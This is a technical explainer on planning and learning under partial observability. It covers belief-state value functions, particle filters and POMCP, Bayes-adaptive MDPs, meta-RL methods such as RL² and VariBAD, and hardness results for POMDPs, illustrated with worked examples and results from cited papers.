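Exact planning over beliefs is possible because the value function is piecewise linear. Let b be the probability that the boss wants a thorough report, and suppose the employee may ask for at most one hint. Writing a thorough report is worth 30b − 20, writing a short one is worth 10 − 30b, and asking once and following the hint is worth 3 whatever b is. Each plan's value is a straight line when plotted against b, and the value function is the highest line at each point. She should ask if b is between 0.23 and 0.77. Allowing more hints adds more plans, and therefore more lines, and widens the range of beliefs at which she should ask.

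The same is true of any POMDP with a limited number of steps and finitely many states, actions and observations. A plan specifies what to do after each possible observation, and its value is linear in the belief. The value function takes the value of the best plan at each belief, so it is made of linear pieces and convex, meaning it curves upwards towards the extremes, where the agent is more certain. Kaelbling and colleagues use this in an exact method called the witness algorithm. It keeps a set of useful plans and searches for a belief, the witness, at which some other plan would do better. When no witness remains, the set is complete. But the number of useful plans can grow very fast, and Murphy reported in 2000 that exact methods could handle only a few dozen states.

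Planners for larger problems approximate the belief, the plan or both. A particle filter represents the belief as a set of guesses about the state, called particles. In the standard version, the agent moves each particle forward with the transition model, weights it by the probability of the actual observation in that particle's state, and draws a new set from the weighted particles, with heavier ones more likely to be drawn. In Tan and Xu's tiger variant, increasing the number of particles from 8 to 512 reduced the error from 0.144 to 0.012.

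*Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) uses a simpler filter that needs only a simulator of the environment. The agent picks a particle at random, simulates its last action from that particle, and keeps the result only if the simulated observation matches the real one. It repeats this until it has enough particles. Suppose half of the employee's particles are "short" and half are "thorough", and she receives a hint for "thorough". Simulations from the "thorough" particles produce that hint 80% of the time, and simulations from the "short" ones produce it 20% of the time, so about 80% of the new set is "thorough", as Bayes' rule requires.

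A particle filter can lose track of the true state if no particle is close to it. Tan and Xu give the example of an item hidden in one of K places, where J random particles all miss the right place with probability (1 − 1/K)^J. With 100 places and 100 particles, that is 37%. If the hidden parameter is fixed, the loss is permanent, because the simulator never changes the parameter and so cannot bring back a lost value. Silver and Veness reduce the problem by adding altered copies of existing particles, for instance by swapping two ships in a game of Battleship.

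Their planner, POMCP, combines this filter with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that evaluates actions by simulating many possible futures. It works as follows:

1. The agent draws a state from its particles and simulates a future from it.
2. While the simulated history is already in the search tree, the agent picks the action with the highest sum of its average result so far and a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. The bonus is c√(log N(h) / N(ha)), where N(h) counts visits to the history h, N(ha) counts how often action a followed it, and c sets the bonus's size.
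3. Once the simulation leaves the tree, the agent acts at random or by a simple rule to the end. It adds one new history to the tree and updates the averages along the way.
4. After many simulations, it takes the action with the best average, receives a real observation, and keeps only the branch of the tree that matches.

The tree branches on histories instead of states, which avoids QMDP's mistake. Each simulation starts from a definite state, but the planned actions can depend only on what the agent would have seen by then. A question therefore has value in the search only if the answer can improve later decisions. Silver and Veness prove that the search converges on the best policy if the belief is correct.

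They tested POMCP on problems far too large for exact methods. On a version of RockSample with 247,808 states, POMCP used 4 seconds of computation during play and matched a leading planner that had computed for about 1,000 seconds beforehand. In a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶ states, where the player sees ghosts only in a direct line of sight, POMCP averaged 260 points, against 130 for a planner that ran simulations without building a tree. In Battleship, it sank all the ships more than 50 moves sooner than random play, but the tree added little because the differences between moves were small and the results of individual simulations varied widely.

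POMCP has trouble when there are many possible observations, because each one starts a new branch and the tree stays shallow. Laouar and colleagues address this by giving the planner two versions of every action, one that uses the resulting observation and one that ignores it. The planner uses the observation only if the expected gain from using it exceeds a set percentage. On three problems, including a game of tag with about 1.5 million possible observations, this planner searched deeper and scored higher than POMCP's tree search. On one of them, even a planner that ignored every future observation beat POMCP's tree search. However, a planner that can ignore observations may underestimate an observation's value and keep ignoring it.

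## How does an agent learn the rules of an environment while acting in it?

The planners described so far need a model of the environment, or at least a simulator. An agent with neither can use the same methods if it treats the unknown rules as part of the hidden state.

In 1960 and 1961, the Soviet control engineer Alexander Feldbaum described an early form of learning about a system while controlling it, which he called dual control. A controller's commands both steer the system and show how it responds, and these two purposes can conflict. The pilot of an unfamiliar aircraft learns more about its handling from a sharp turn than from flying straight, but the turn is riskier and may lead away from the destination.

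### Planning with unknown rules

A Bayes-adaptive MDP is a decision problem whose state includes the agent's belief about the unknown rules. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) traces the model to work by Martin in 1967 and a 2002 doctoral thesis by Michael Duff. The agent begins with a prior over the possible environments, each with its own transition and reward functions. The state is a pair (s, b), where s is the visible state and b is the belief. When the agent takes action a, the next visible state is s′ with probability Σ_M b(M) T_M(s′ | s, a), the average of the transition probabilities in each possible environment M, weighted by the belief. The belief update and the expected reward work as in any POMDP, with possible environments in place of hidden states.

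The agent can calculate all of these, so the MDP with unknown rules becomes a larger MDP with known rules. The best policy for the larger MDP is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected reward given the prior. It explores only to the extent that exploring raises the expected reward in the time available. A new employee who does not know how approvals work might submit a small request first, but only if she expects to submit larger ones later.

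Sometimes the environment's state is hidden as well as its rules. In *The Infinite Partially Observable Markov Decision Process* (Doshi-Velez, 2009), the agent keeps a set of sampled models and a belief about the current state under each one. To keep the search short, it assumes that beyond a certain depth it will learn the true model at the next step. QMDP makes a similar assumption about the state.

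### How environments may differ

The Bayes-adaptive MDP allows any of the environment's rules to be unknown. Even an environment with 10 states and 5 actions has 450 free transition probabilities, 9 for each of the 50 combinations of state and action. Other models assume that the possible environments have more in common. An agent can plan under these models by solving a Bayes-adaptive MDP with a prior narrow enough to match that assumption.

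In a hidden-parameter MDP, a few numbers θ determine how the environment responds, through a transition function T(s′ | s, a, θ). An agent that has learned how θ affects the dynamics needs to infer only those numbers in a new environment. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris tested this on the cart and pole. Their model learned from seven combinations of pole mass and length, then received 50 observations of each test pole. Its average squared error was about a third of that of a model that pooled the data as if all the poles were the same when predicting changes in the cart's velocity, and about a sixth when predicting changes in the pole's. A model that used only the 50 new observations had even larger errors than the pooled model.

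A parameter that may change during a task, as in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, also needs its own transition function.

A latent MDP replaces the parameters with a finite list. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, define it as a set of M MDPs with the same states and actions. The environment picks one at random at the start of each episode and does not reveal which. The belief is then just M probabilities, and the agent updates each one by

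b′(m) ∝ b(m) × T_m(s′ | s, a) × R_m(r | s, a)

where R_m(r | s, a) is the probability of reward r in MDP m. Rewards therefore count as evidence in the same way as transitions. If an office might use any of three approval processes, the employee's belief about them consists of three numbers. The processes may have nothing in common, whereas a hidden-parameter MDP is most useful when similar values of θ produce similar dynamics.

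Kwon and colleagues note that in a latent MDP, the best memoryless policy earns at least 1/M of the reward that the best policy with memory earns, provided the M possible MDPs are equally likely and rewards are never negative. An agent can guarantee this fraction by always playing the best policy for the MDP that offers the most reward. It meets that MDP in one episode out of M on average, and no policy can average more than that MDP's best reward.

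The same problem can fit several of these models. *Back to the Future* (Ponnambalam, Kamran and colleagues, 2022) recasts the tiger problem as a hidden-parameter MDP in which the tiger's position is the parameter and the sounds are the visible states. This works if opening a door ends the episode, because the tiger's position then stays the same throughout. Because there are only two possible positions, the problem is also a latent MDP.

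### A two-step example

Suppose an agent gets two pulls, and on each it can choose either of two levers, or "arms". Arm A always gives a reward of 0.5. Arm B gives a reward of either 1 or 0. The agent thinks arm B is equally likely to be a good arm, which gives 1 with probability 0.9, or a bad one, which gives 1 with probability 0.1.

An agent that never tries B earns 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.00. But the first pull of B is also worth 0.5 on average, so trying it costs nothing. If B pays, the probability that it is good rises to 0.9, and another pull of B is worth 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If B does not pay, another pull is worth only 0.18, so the agent should switch to A. Both results are equally likely, and the Bayes-optimal policy is worth

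0.5 + 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.16

The gain of 0.16 comes entirely from the second pull, where the agent can use what it learned from the first.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is a simpler way to explore. The agent draws one hypothesis at random, with probabilities set by its current belief, and acts as if that hypothesis were true. In this example, it draws "good" or "bad" with equal probability, then pulls B if it drew "good" and A if it drew "bad". Before the second pull, it draws again from its updated belief. The table compares these policies and shows what happens if A gives a reward of 0.6 instead.

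| Policy | Expected total if A pays 0.5 | Expected total if A pays 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Never try B | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Thompson sampling | 1.064 | 1.164 |
| Try B, keep it if it pays, otherwise switch to A | 1.16 | 1.21 |
| Know B's type in advance | 1.40 | 1.50 |

When A gives a reward of 0.5, Thompson sampling falls 0.096 short of the Bayes-optimal policy. Of this gap, 0.08 arises because the agent starts with A half the time and learns nothing about B. The other 0.016 arises because, even after trying B, the agent has a one-in-ten chance of sampling the less likely hypothesis and acting on it.

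When A gives a reward of 0.6, the first pull of B gives 0.1 less than A on average. It is still worth making because it raises the expected value of the second pull by 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.6) = 0.11. In this case, Thompson sampling does worse than never trying B, because it sometimes tries B for the first time on the last pull, when the agent can no longer use what it learns.

In a game of two pulls, B is not worth trying if A's average reward per pull is above about 0.607. In a longer game, B can be worth trying even when A's average is higher than that. With ten pulls and an average reward of 0.7 from A, an agent that tries B once, then stays with B if that pull was rewarded and switches to A if it was not, has an expected total of 7.34, compared with 7 for an agent that never tries B.

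### Training a network to explore

Exact Bayes-optimal planning is practical only in very small problems. Meta-reinforcement learning can approximate it by training a network on many environments drawn from the prior, without explicitly calculating beliefs.

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, did this with a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal memory from one step to the next. Training works as follows:

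1. The environment draws a new task at random. The network will have several episodes in which to deal with it.
2. At each step, the network receives the current state, its last action, the last reward, and a signal that shows whether an episode has just ended. It then chooses an action.
3. The network keeps its memory when an episode ends but loses it when the task changes.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights, its trained internal numbers, to increase the total reward over all the episodes of a task.

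The name refers to two kinds of learning: slow changes to the network's weights over many tasks, and fast changes to its memory within one task. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the incentive to explore is implicit, because a network that learns about its task early can get more reward in later episodes.

Duan and colleagues compared the trained network with standard methods on problems like the two-arm example, but with more arms and all of them uncertain. One of those methods, the Gittins index, gives each arm a score that includes the value of learning more about it. It is Bayes-optimal for an endless game with discounted rewards. Each row of the table gives the average total reward over 1,000 problems.

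| Problem | Random choice | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² could slightly beat the Gittins index on short games because it trained for exactly the number of pulls in those games. In the longest game it fell clearly behind because reinforcement learning failed to find as good a policy. The same architecture was capable of such a policy, since it matched the Gittins index when Duan and colleagues trained it to imitate that method's choices.

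The pattern was similar in random MDPs with 10 states and 5 actions. RL² scored higher than the best standard method over 10 episodes (156.2 against 150.2) but lower over 100 episodes (1,913.7 against 1,973.9).

### An explicit belief about the task

An RL² network has to discover for itself that it should keep track of its uncertainty. VariBAD, the method that Zintgraf and colleagues introduced, makes the belief explicit. It describes each task by a short list of numbers, m, whose meaning it learns in training, and has three parts:

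- **An encoder** reads the history and outputs a probability distribution over m, in the form of a mean and a variance for each number.
- **A decoder** takes a value of m and predicts transitions and rewards.
- **A policy** receives the visible state and the encoder's distribution, and chooses an action.

The encoder and decoder learn together by maximising, at each step t,

E[log p(τ | m)] − KL(q_t(m) ‖ q_{t−1}(m))

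Here q_t is the encoder's distribution at step t, and τ is the whole sequence of states and rewards, including those after step t. The first term is higher when the decoder predicts the sequence well. The second subtracts a penalty for changing the distribution, measured by the KL divergence, so a change is worthwhile only if it improves predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Because the decoder must predict the future as well as the past, the encoder learns to make inferences about places the agent has not visited. The agent does not need the decoder after training.

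The policy needs the whole distribution for the same reason a planner needs the whole belief state. Ponnambalam and colleagues also give their policy a measure of uncertainty alongside its best guess, so it can learn when to gather information.

Zintgraf and colleagues tested VariBAD on a 5 × 5 grid with a hidden goal. The agent starts in a corner, and the goal may be in any cell not next to the start. The reward is 1 for each step at the goal and −0.1 for every other step. Each episode lasts 15 steps, after which the agent returns to the corner but the goal stays where it was. The Bayes-optimal policy sweeps through the possible cells without wasting moves, then returns directly to the goal in later episodes. Thompson sampling picks one possible cell, takes the shortest route there, and picks another if the goal is elsewhere, so it often crosses cells it has already checked.

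From the second episode on, the Bayes-optimal agent matched an agent that knew the goal. VariBAD did so from the third, while Thompson sampling needed six episodes. VariBAD's internal belief predicted no reward in cells the agent had visited, and its variance fell almost to zero once the agent found the goal.

In four harder tests with simulated walking and running robots, only VariBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode. PEARL, which explores much like Thompson sampling, began to perform well in the third episode. PEARL's disadvantage depends on the task. In *Memory Sequence Length of Data Sampling Impacts the Adaptation of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Qian and Liu (2024) found that PEARL and a version of VariBAD reached similar training scores on two tasks with frequent rewards, but the version of VariBAD did much better on a third task, where a robot had to find a target on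 a semicircle and was rewarded only for reaching it.

### Comparing trained agents with Bayes-optimal ones

A high score does not show that a network has learned anything like a belief. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) examined whether networks had done so, using 14 problems small enough to solve exactly. In ten of them, the network had to predict the next observation, such as the next toss of a coin with an unknown bias. The other four were two-armed bandit problems. Each episode lasted 20 steps.

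After training, the networks made almost the same predictions and earned almost the same rewards as the Bayes-optimal agents. Networks that started from different random weights also converged on the same behaviour.

Mikulik and colleagues then compared what the two kinds of agent remembered. A Bayes-optimal agent that predicts coin tosses needs to remember only how many heads and tails it has seen. They trained a second network to translate the recurrent network's memory into these counts, and the translation preserved the predictions well. Translating the counts back into the recurrent network's memory was less accurate, probably because that memory also stores irrelevant details, such as the order of the tosses.

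This is good evidence that the networks tracked the right quantities, but the part based on translating their memories is weak. The memories of untrained networks in the two-arm problems also translated well, probably because a large random network gives almost every history a distinct memory. The match in behaviour is stronger evidence because only trained networks showed it. The results may not extend to larger problems, where training may stop at a worse policy and researchers have no exact solution to compare it with.

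### Randomised physics and the robot hand

In the best-known early test on a physical machine, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) trained a policy entirely in simulation and then ran it on a real five-fingered hand (*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*). A standard program worked out which faces to turn, and the policy had to turn them without dropping the cube.

No simulation matches a real hand exactly, so the team used domain randomisation, which means varying simulated physical properties, such as sizes, masses and gravity, from one training episode to the next. The policy had a memory but did not receive these values directly. Training began in a single environment, and an algorithm widened the ranges of these values as the policy improved.

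Broader training greatly improved performance on the real hand. On a simpler task, turning a block to a series of up to 50 target positions, a policy trained on manually chosen ranges averaged 42.5 successes in simulation but only 2.7 on the real hand. A policy trained for the same time on automatically widened ranges averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 on the real hand. With much longer training, these averages rose to 46.7 and 32.0.

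In 10 trials, the best policy completed a full scramble of the Rubik's cube twice and got at least halfway six times. A full scramble is as hard as solving the cube. The policy relied on a cube with built-in sensors. With cameras alone, it got halfway twice and never finished.

Akkaya and colleagues also tested whether the policy inferred the physics while acting. In 10,000 simulated trials, the time to flip the cube fell by about 1.6 seconds over a trial, to about 4 seconds. When they erased the policy's memory partway through, flips slowed down and then sped up again, so the policy was using something it had learned during the trial.

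To find out what a policy had learned while turning a cube with a robot hand, researchers trained small networks to predict from the policy's memory whether a physical quantity was above or below average. At the start of a trial, these predictions were little better than guesses. Within about ten seconds, accuracy for the cube's size exceeded 80%. Accuracy for its mass stayed between 50% and 60%, perhaps because mass matters less when the hand turns the cube slowly and deliberately. Another policy, which handled a block and tossed it around more, held more information about mass in its memory.

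An agent in an environment with randomised physics does not always need to infer anything from its history. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a grid with a hidden wind. An agent in the open drifts downwind, so its position already shows the wind's direction. An agent against the downwind wall does not drift, so the wind hardly affects its next position.

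Researchers measured how much knowing the wind would improve the best possible prediction of the next state. Averaged evenly over all positions, with no clue about the wind, the gain was 0.871 nats, a unit of information. It was 0.077 nats for an agent that moved at random and knew only its current state and action, because that state already held clues about the wind. Moving the agent to a random position every two steps erased most of these clues and raised the gain to 0.723 nats. A trained policy would visit different positions, so it would need its own measurement. Still, a good score in an environment with random physics may be weak evidence that an agent can infer hidden parameters.

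### In-context reinforcement learning

Many researchers now call this kind of adaptation in-context reinforcement learning. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it as solving new tasks using additional context, such as the history of observations and actions, without changing the network's weights. RL² is an early example. Newer systems often use transformers, which can process a long history directly and are the type of network behind most language models.

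*Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes two ways to train such agents. Reinforcement pretraining, used in RL², rewards the network for doing well on many tasks without specifying how it should learn. The other method records another algorithm as it gradually masters many tasks, then trains the network to imitate these records so that it learns to improve as that algorithm did.

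After either kind of training, a network's performance on a new task can improve as the context grows. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the only plausible explanation is that the network carries out some form of reinforcement learning as it processes its input. Mikulik and colleagues' results support this for small problems. But a network might also just recognise which familiar task it faces. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, treat it as unresolved when a network learns from its context rather than merely responding to it.

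These agents sometimes adapt well beyond their training tasks. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* calls such generalisation remarkable but warns that researchers have overlooked its safety. An agent exploring an unfamiliar environment may do damage before it learns to avoid it. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025), a single racing policy drove 100 vehicles it had not seen in training. It inferred how each handled from recent states and actions, and performed as well as or better than existing methods.

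### When adaptation fails

A Bayes-optimal agent is optimal only for its prior, and in meta-reinforcement learning the training tasks serve as the prior. Suppose an agent has trained on the two-arm problem, where B pays with probability 0.9 or 0.1. In its new task, B pays with probability 0.4 and A always pays 0.3. B is the better arm, but neither of the agent's hypotheses about it is true. Each success multiplies the odds that B is good by nine, and each failure divides them by nine. Since failures are more common, the agent eventually becomes confident that B pays with probability 0.1 and settles on A. Pulling A gives no information about B, so the agent never finds out that B would pay 0.1 more per pull on average.

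*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) notes that Bayes-optimal agents act in new situations as if the uncertainty were known, whereas people tend to be more careful when they lack knowledge. The paper proposes changes to meta-training that make agents sensitive to their own lack of knowledge, and tests them on simple decision problems.

Zintgraf and colleagues expect VariBAD to fail in two ways on unfamiliar tasks. The encoder may infer an inaccurate belief from the history, and even if the belief is accurate, the policy may choose poor actions because that belief never occurred in training. They suggest that a sudden rise in the decoder's prediction errors could serve as a warning.

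Wider training helps, as the robot hand showed, but it does not remove the problem of change during an episode. After ten successes in a row, the agent in the two-arm problem puts the odds that B is good at 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, to one. If B then turned bad, the agent would need ten more failures than successes to return to even odds, because it assumes B never changes and so gives old evidence as much weight as new.

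Run and Ding call this the problem of stale context. An agent has to decide which parts of its history still describe its environment, and old evidence may become useful again if earlier conditions return. They argue that the usual tests, which measure performance on new but unchanging tasks, cannot show whether an agent recovers from a change. Akkaya and colleagues did test this recovery with the robot hand in simulation. When they changed the physics partway through a trial, the policy failed more often than when they erased its memory and left the physics alone, probably because it kept making movements that suited the old physics. It recovered over the following flips, so its memory was not permanently stuck.

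When context is not enough, an agent can also update its weights after deployment. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares adapting through context with updating weights in large language model agents. Its results suggest that the two can work together, because further reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable results can improve how an agent uses its stored experience.

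## Why is exact inference out of reach, and what do trained agents do instead?

Updating a belief takes little computation if the agent knows the model and there are few states. Finding the best action for every belief that might arise takes far more computation, and an agent that doesn't know the model also needs enough experience to learn it. In the worst case, both planning and learning are infeasible. Trained agents still do well on many partially observed tasks, because those tasks are easier than the worst case and an approximate solution is often good enough.

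### Planning with a known model

Planning is fast when the agent sees the state. In *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) estimate that planning takes about K⁴ operations for an MDP with at most K states, K actions and K steps. For K = 100, that is 100 million operations, which take about a second on a laptop.

In a POMDP, a plan has to specify an action for every sequence of observations the agent might receive. Suppose there are two actions and two observations. A five-step plan then contains 31 choices: 1 for the first step, 2 for the next, and so on up to 16 for the last. This gives 2³¹ possible plans, or about two billion. A ten-step plan contains 1,023 choices, and the number of possible plans has 308 digits.

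An algorithm can avoid checking every plan, but probably none is fast on every POMDP. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that planning over a limited number of steps in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long the calculation takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. A fast algorithm for POMDP planning would therefore also give a fast way to solve every NP-complete problem, including many scheduling and routing problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

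If the agent receives no observations, planning is only NP-complete. The plan is then a single list of actions, and a computer can quickly evaluate any proposed list. Observations make planning harder because the plan has to include a response to each possible observation.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that an agent most likely cannot act optimally with a reasonable amount of computation per step, even after unlimited computation beforehand. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) cites later proofs that even finding a policy within a fixed error of the best value is PSPACE-hard in general.

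### Planning without a time limit

Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* that if the agent may act forever, it is undecidable whether a POMDP has a policy whose value exceeds a given threshold. No algorithm can answer this correctly for every POMDP, however much time and memory it has.

This matters less in practice when the agent discounts later rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, everything after the first 66 steps is worth less than 0.01 in total, so an algorithm can ignore it and solve a 66-step problem instead. That problem is solvable in principle, though it may still take far too long. An algorithm can estimate the value to any precision this way, but it may never determine which side of the threshold the value is on, because the two may be exactly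 equal.

Madani and colleagues showed that without discounting, even approximation is impossible in general. For example, no algorithm can always estimate the best average reward per step over an endless run. Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie (2026), in *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs with Long-Run Average Objectives*, found that an algorithm can estimate this average if, at every step, the agent has some chance of learning the exact state. One of their examples is a sensor that either reports the true value or fails and reports nothing.

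In such environments an algorithm can estimate the best average reward, but the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so any algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case. This is proven, while the corresponding claim about PSPACE is only believed. The problem remains EXPTIME-complete even if the estimate can be off by almost 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Learning a combination lock

For an agent that doesn't know the model, the number of episodes it needs can be a bigger obstacle than computing time. Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, explain this with a combination lock. The agent starts in a good state and stays there as long as it takes the right action at each step. A single wrong action puts it in a bad state for the rest of the episode. The two states produce the same observations until the last step, when the agent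 gets a reward of 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad one.

Suppose the code has six digits. After a failed attempt, the agent does not know which digit was wrong, so it can only try another code. There are a million codes, so the agent will need about half a million episodes on average. Each extra digit multiplies this by ten. With A actions and H steps, the number of episodes grows exponentially in H, and no learning algorithm can avoid this.

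If the agent could see its state after each digit, it would need at most 55 episodes, because there would be at most nine failures for each of the six digits and then one success. An unreliable sensor also helps a great deal. Suppose it reports "good" or "bad" after each digit, and the agent tests one digit at a time. The agent repeats each test until one kind of report is far enough ahead to keep the total risk of a mistake below 2%. The table shows roughly how many episodes the agent needs if the right digit is always the last one it tries.

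| Sensor accuracy | α | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 6,000 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 600 |
| 100% | 1 | 55 |

α measures how informative the observations are. Liu and colleagues define it as the smallest singular value of the matrix that contains the probability of each observation in each state. For a sensor with two states and two readings, it shows how much of the difference between two beliefs remains in the predictions based on them. Suppose one employee gives "thorough" a probability of 0.9, another gives it 0.1, and the boss's hints are right 80% of the time. The first employee expects a hint for "thorough" with probability 0.74, and the second with probability 0.26. Their beliefs differ by 0.8 and their predictions by 0.48, so α is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6.

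### Conditions that make learning feasible

Liu and colleagues call a POMDP weakly revealing if α is above some positive minimum at every step. They prove that an agent can then find a nearly optimal policy in a number of episodes that is polynomial in the numbers of states, actions, observations and steps, and in 1/α. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. It keeps every model that explains the data so far almost as well as the best one does.
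2. Among these models, it finds the one with the highest achievable reward and follows the best policy for that model for one episode.
3. It adds the results to the data.

This optimism makes the agent explore. The agent gets the high reward if the chosen model is right, and if the model is wrong in a way that affects the reward, the new data are evidence against it. However, step 2 requires the agent to solve a planning problem many times, so the algorithm needs fewer episodes but an enormous amount of computation.

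Sometimes a single observation cannot distinguish the states but a series of m observations can. Liu and colleagues extend their result to this case, but the number of episodes can grow as A^(m−1). They prove that this growth is unavoidable, because an agent may have to take several correct actions in a row before it learns anything, as with a combination lock.

Letting an agent measure the hidden state can remove the lock. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) studies environments in which the agent can choose to do this. If the reward depends only on what the agent sees, such environments always meet the condition for m = 2, so the number of episodes needed is polynomial. An information-gathering action can therefore help an agent learn how its environment works as well as choose what to do next.

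Liu and colleagues note that latent MDPs are also hard to learn in the worst case, even though the hidden part stays fixed during each episode. They add that learning becomes easier if the agent finds out at the end of each episode which MDP it was in.

Some features of an environment remain hidden however much data the agent collects. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (Shaw, Manderson and colleagues, 2026) presents two POMDPs that have different transitions but the same probabilities for every sequence of observations, whatever actions the agent takes. If the reward is one of the observations, the difference cannot affect how well the agent does, but it may matter if someone later gives the agent a new goal that depends on it. The paper's method therefore learns only the transitions between distinguishable groups of states.

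### Why a short window can be enough

Informative observations can also make planning easier, because they make old observations redundant. Golowich and colleagues call a POMDP γ-observable if, for any two beliefs b and b′,

‖Ob − Ob′‖₁ ≥ γ ‖b − b′‖₁

Here Ob is the distribution of observations that belief b predicts, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute differences. For the two-state sensor in the lock example, γ equals α.

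The condition has to hold for all beliefs, which is stricter than requiring any two states to look different. Suppose a boss wants a report that is either short or long and either formal or casual, and each of his remarks reveals one of these two preferences at random. Any two sets of wishes give different probabilities for his next remark. But an employee who thinks "short and formal" and "long and casual" are equally likely would predict the same probabilities as one who is torn between "short and casual" and "long and formal". She can combine several remarks to work out what he wants if his wishes stay fixed, but may not be able to if they keep changing. Golowich and colleagues show that planning can remain intractable when individual states look different but some beliefs do not.

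When the stricter condition holds, an agent that starts with the wrong belief soon corrects it. If one agent starts with the right belief and another with a uniform one, and both see the same actions and observations, the expected difference between their beliefs after t steps is at most S(1 − γ⁴)ᵗ, where S is the number of states. An agent can therefore reach nearly the right belief by starting from a uniform one and updating it using only a recent window of actions and observations.

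The boss's hints show how quickly this can happen. Suppose the boss has given a great many hints, and they are right 80% of the time. An employee who remembers them all is practically certain what the boss wants. One who remembers only the last four assigns the wrong report an average probability of 13%. This falls to 2.5% for an employee who remembers ten hints, and to 0.2% for one who remembers twenty. A short memory works here because the boss keeps giving hints. In the T-maze, nothing in the corridor repeats the signal from the start, so γ is 0.

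Golowich and colleagues use this to plan with policies that depend only on a recent window. If γ is fixed, their algorithm takes quasipolynomial time, roughly n to the power log n. For n = 1,000, that is about 10³⁰ operations, compared with 10³⁰¹ for an exponential algorithm that takes 2ⁿ. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how long certain logic problems take. Their later paper *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) uses the same property of beliefs to learn an unknown environment in quasipolynomial time.

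Dobson and colleagues have since weakened the condition. They call a POMDP ρ-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from the latest observation is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. If ρ is 0.5, at least one of the last 20 guesses is very likely to be right. If the agent knew which one was right, it could ignore everything before that guess. It doesn't know, so their planner keeps the recent history together with a probability for each possible time of the last correct guess.

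This approach works even in some environments where a short window does not. Dobson and colleagues give an example in which the time an agent takes to forget a wrong starting belief grows in proportion to the number of states. Their condition is also easier to check, because finding the best ρ takes polynomial time, whereas finding the best γ is NP-hard.

Decodability makes planning easier, but not learning. In any environment with two hidden states, a random guess at the state is right half the time, so ρ is at least 0.5 even if the observations reveal nothing. Planning in the combination lock is therefore easy for an agent that already knows the code.

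Even the improved planning bound is far too large for practical use. With ρ = 0.5, 100 steps and an allowed error of 0.1, the planner keeps the last 52 steps. With just two states, two actions and two observations, the bound on the number of recent histories alone is 8⁵², or about 10⁴⁷. These results are useful because they show that a problem is easier when observations keep revealing the hidden state.

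### How networks compress the history

In practice, researchers usually give the agent a neural network with some form of memory and train it by trial and error. They do not prove that the result is close to optimal. Frame stacking is the simplest form of memory and corresponds to the short window in the theory.

A recurrent network instead keeps a fixed-length list of numbers, h, and updates it at every step from its old value, the last action and the new observation. The belief update has the same form, so a recurrent network can in principle learn to carry a belief in h. The computation per step stays the same however long the episode lasts. But the network has to select what to keep from each observation as it arrives, before it is clear what will be needed later.

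A transformer keeps the earlier observations themselves and, at each step, calculates how much weight to give each of them. It can therefore use a detail that becomes relevant only later. But the memory and computation it needs grow with the length of the history, and it cannot use anything outside its context window. In agents built on language models, the harness (the software around the model) may also shorten the history before the model receives it.

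In a 2021 paper, Ni and colleagues found that a tuned recurrent agent did better than specialised POMDP methods in 18 of 21 environments. Researchers had designed specialised methods because many thought plain recurrent networks were too weak for POMDPs. The paper found that much of the difference came from implementation details, including whether the part that chooses actions and the part that estimates future rewards have separate memories.

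### Remembering and assigning credit

An agent can remember everything and still not learn which of its actions led to a reward. Learning this is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as the delay between action and reward grows. Suppose an agent picks up a key that will open a door 500 steps later. If it can always see that it is carrying the key, it doesn't need memory, but it still has to learn that picking up the key was worthwhile. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that comes 500 steps later adds only 0.007 to the value of picking up the key.

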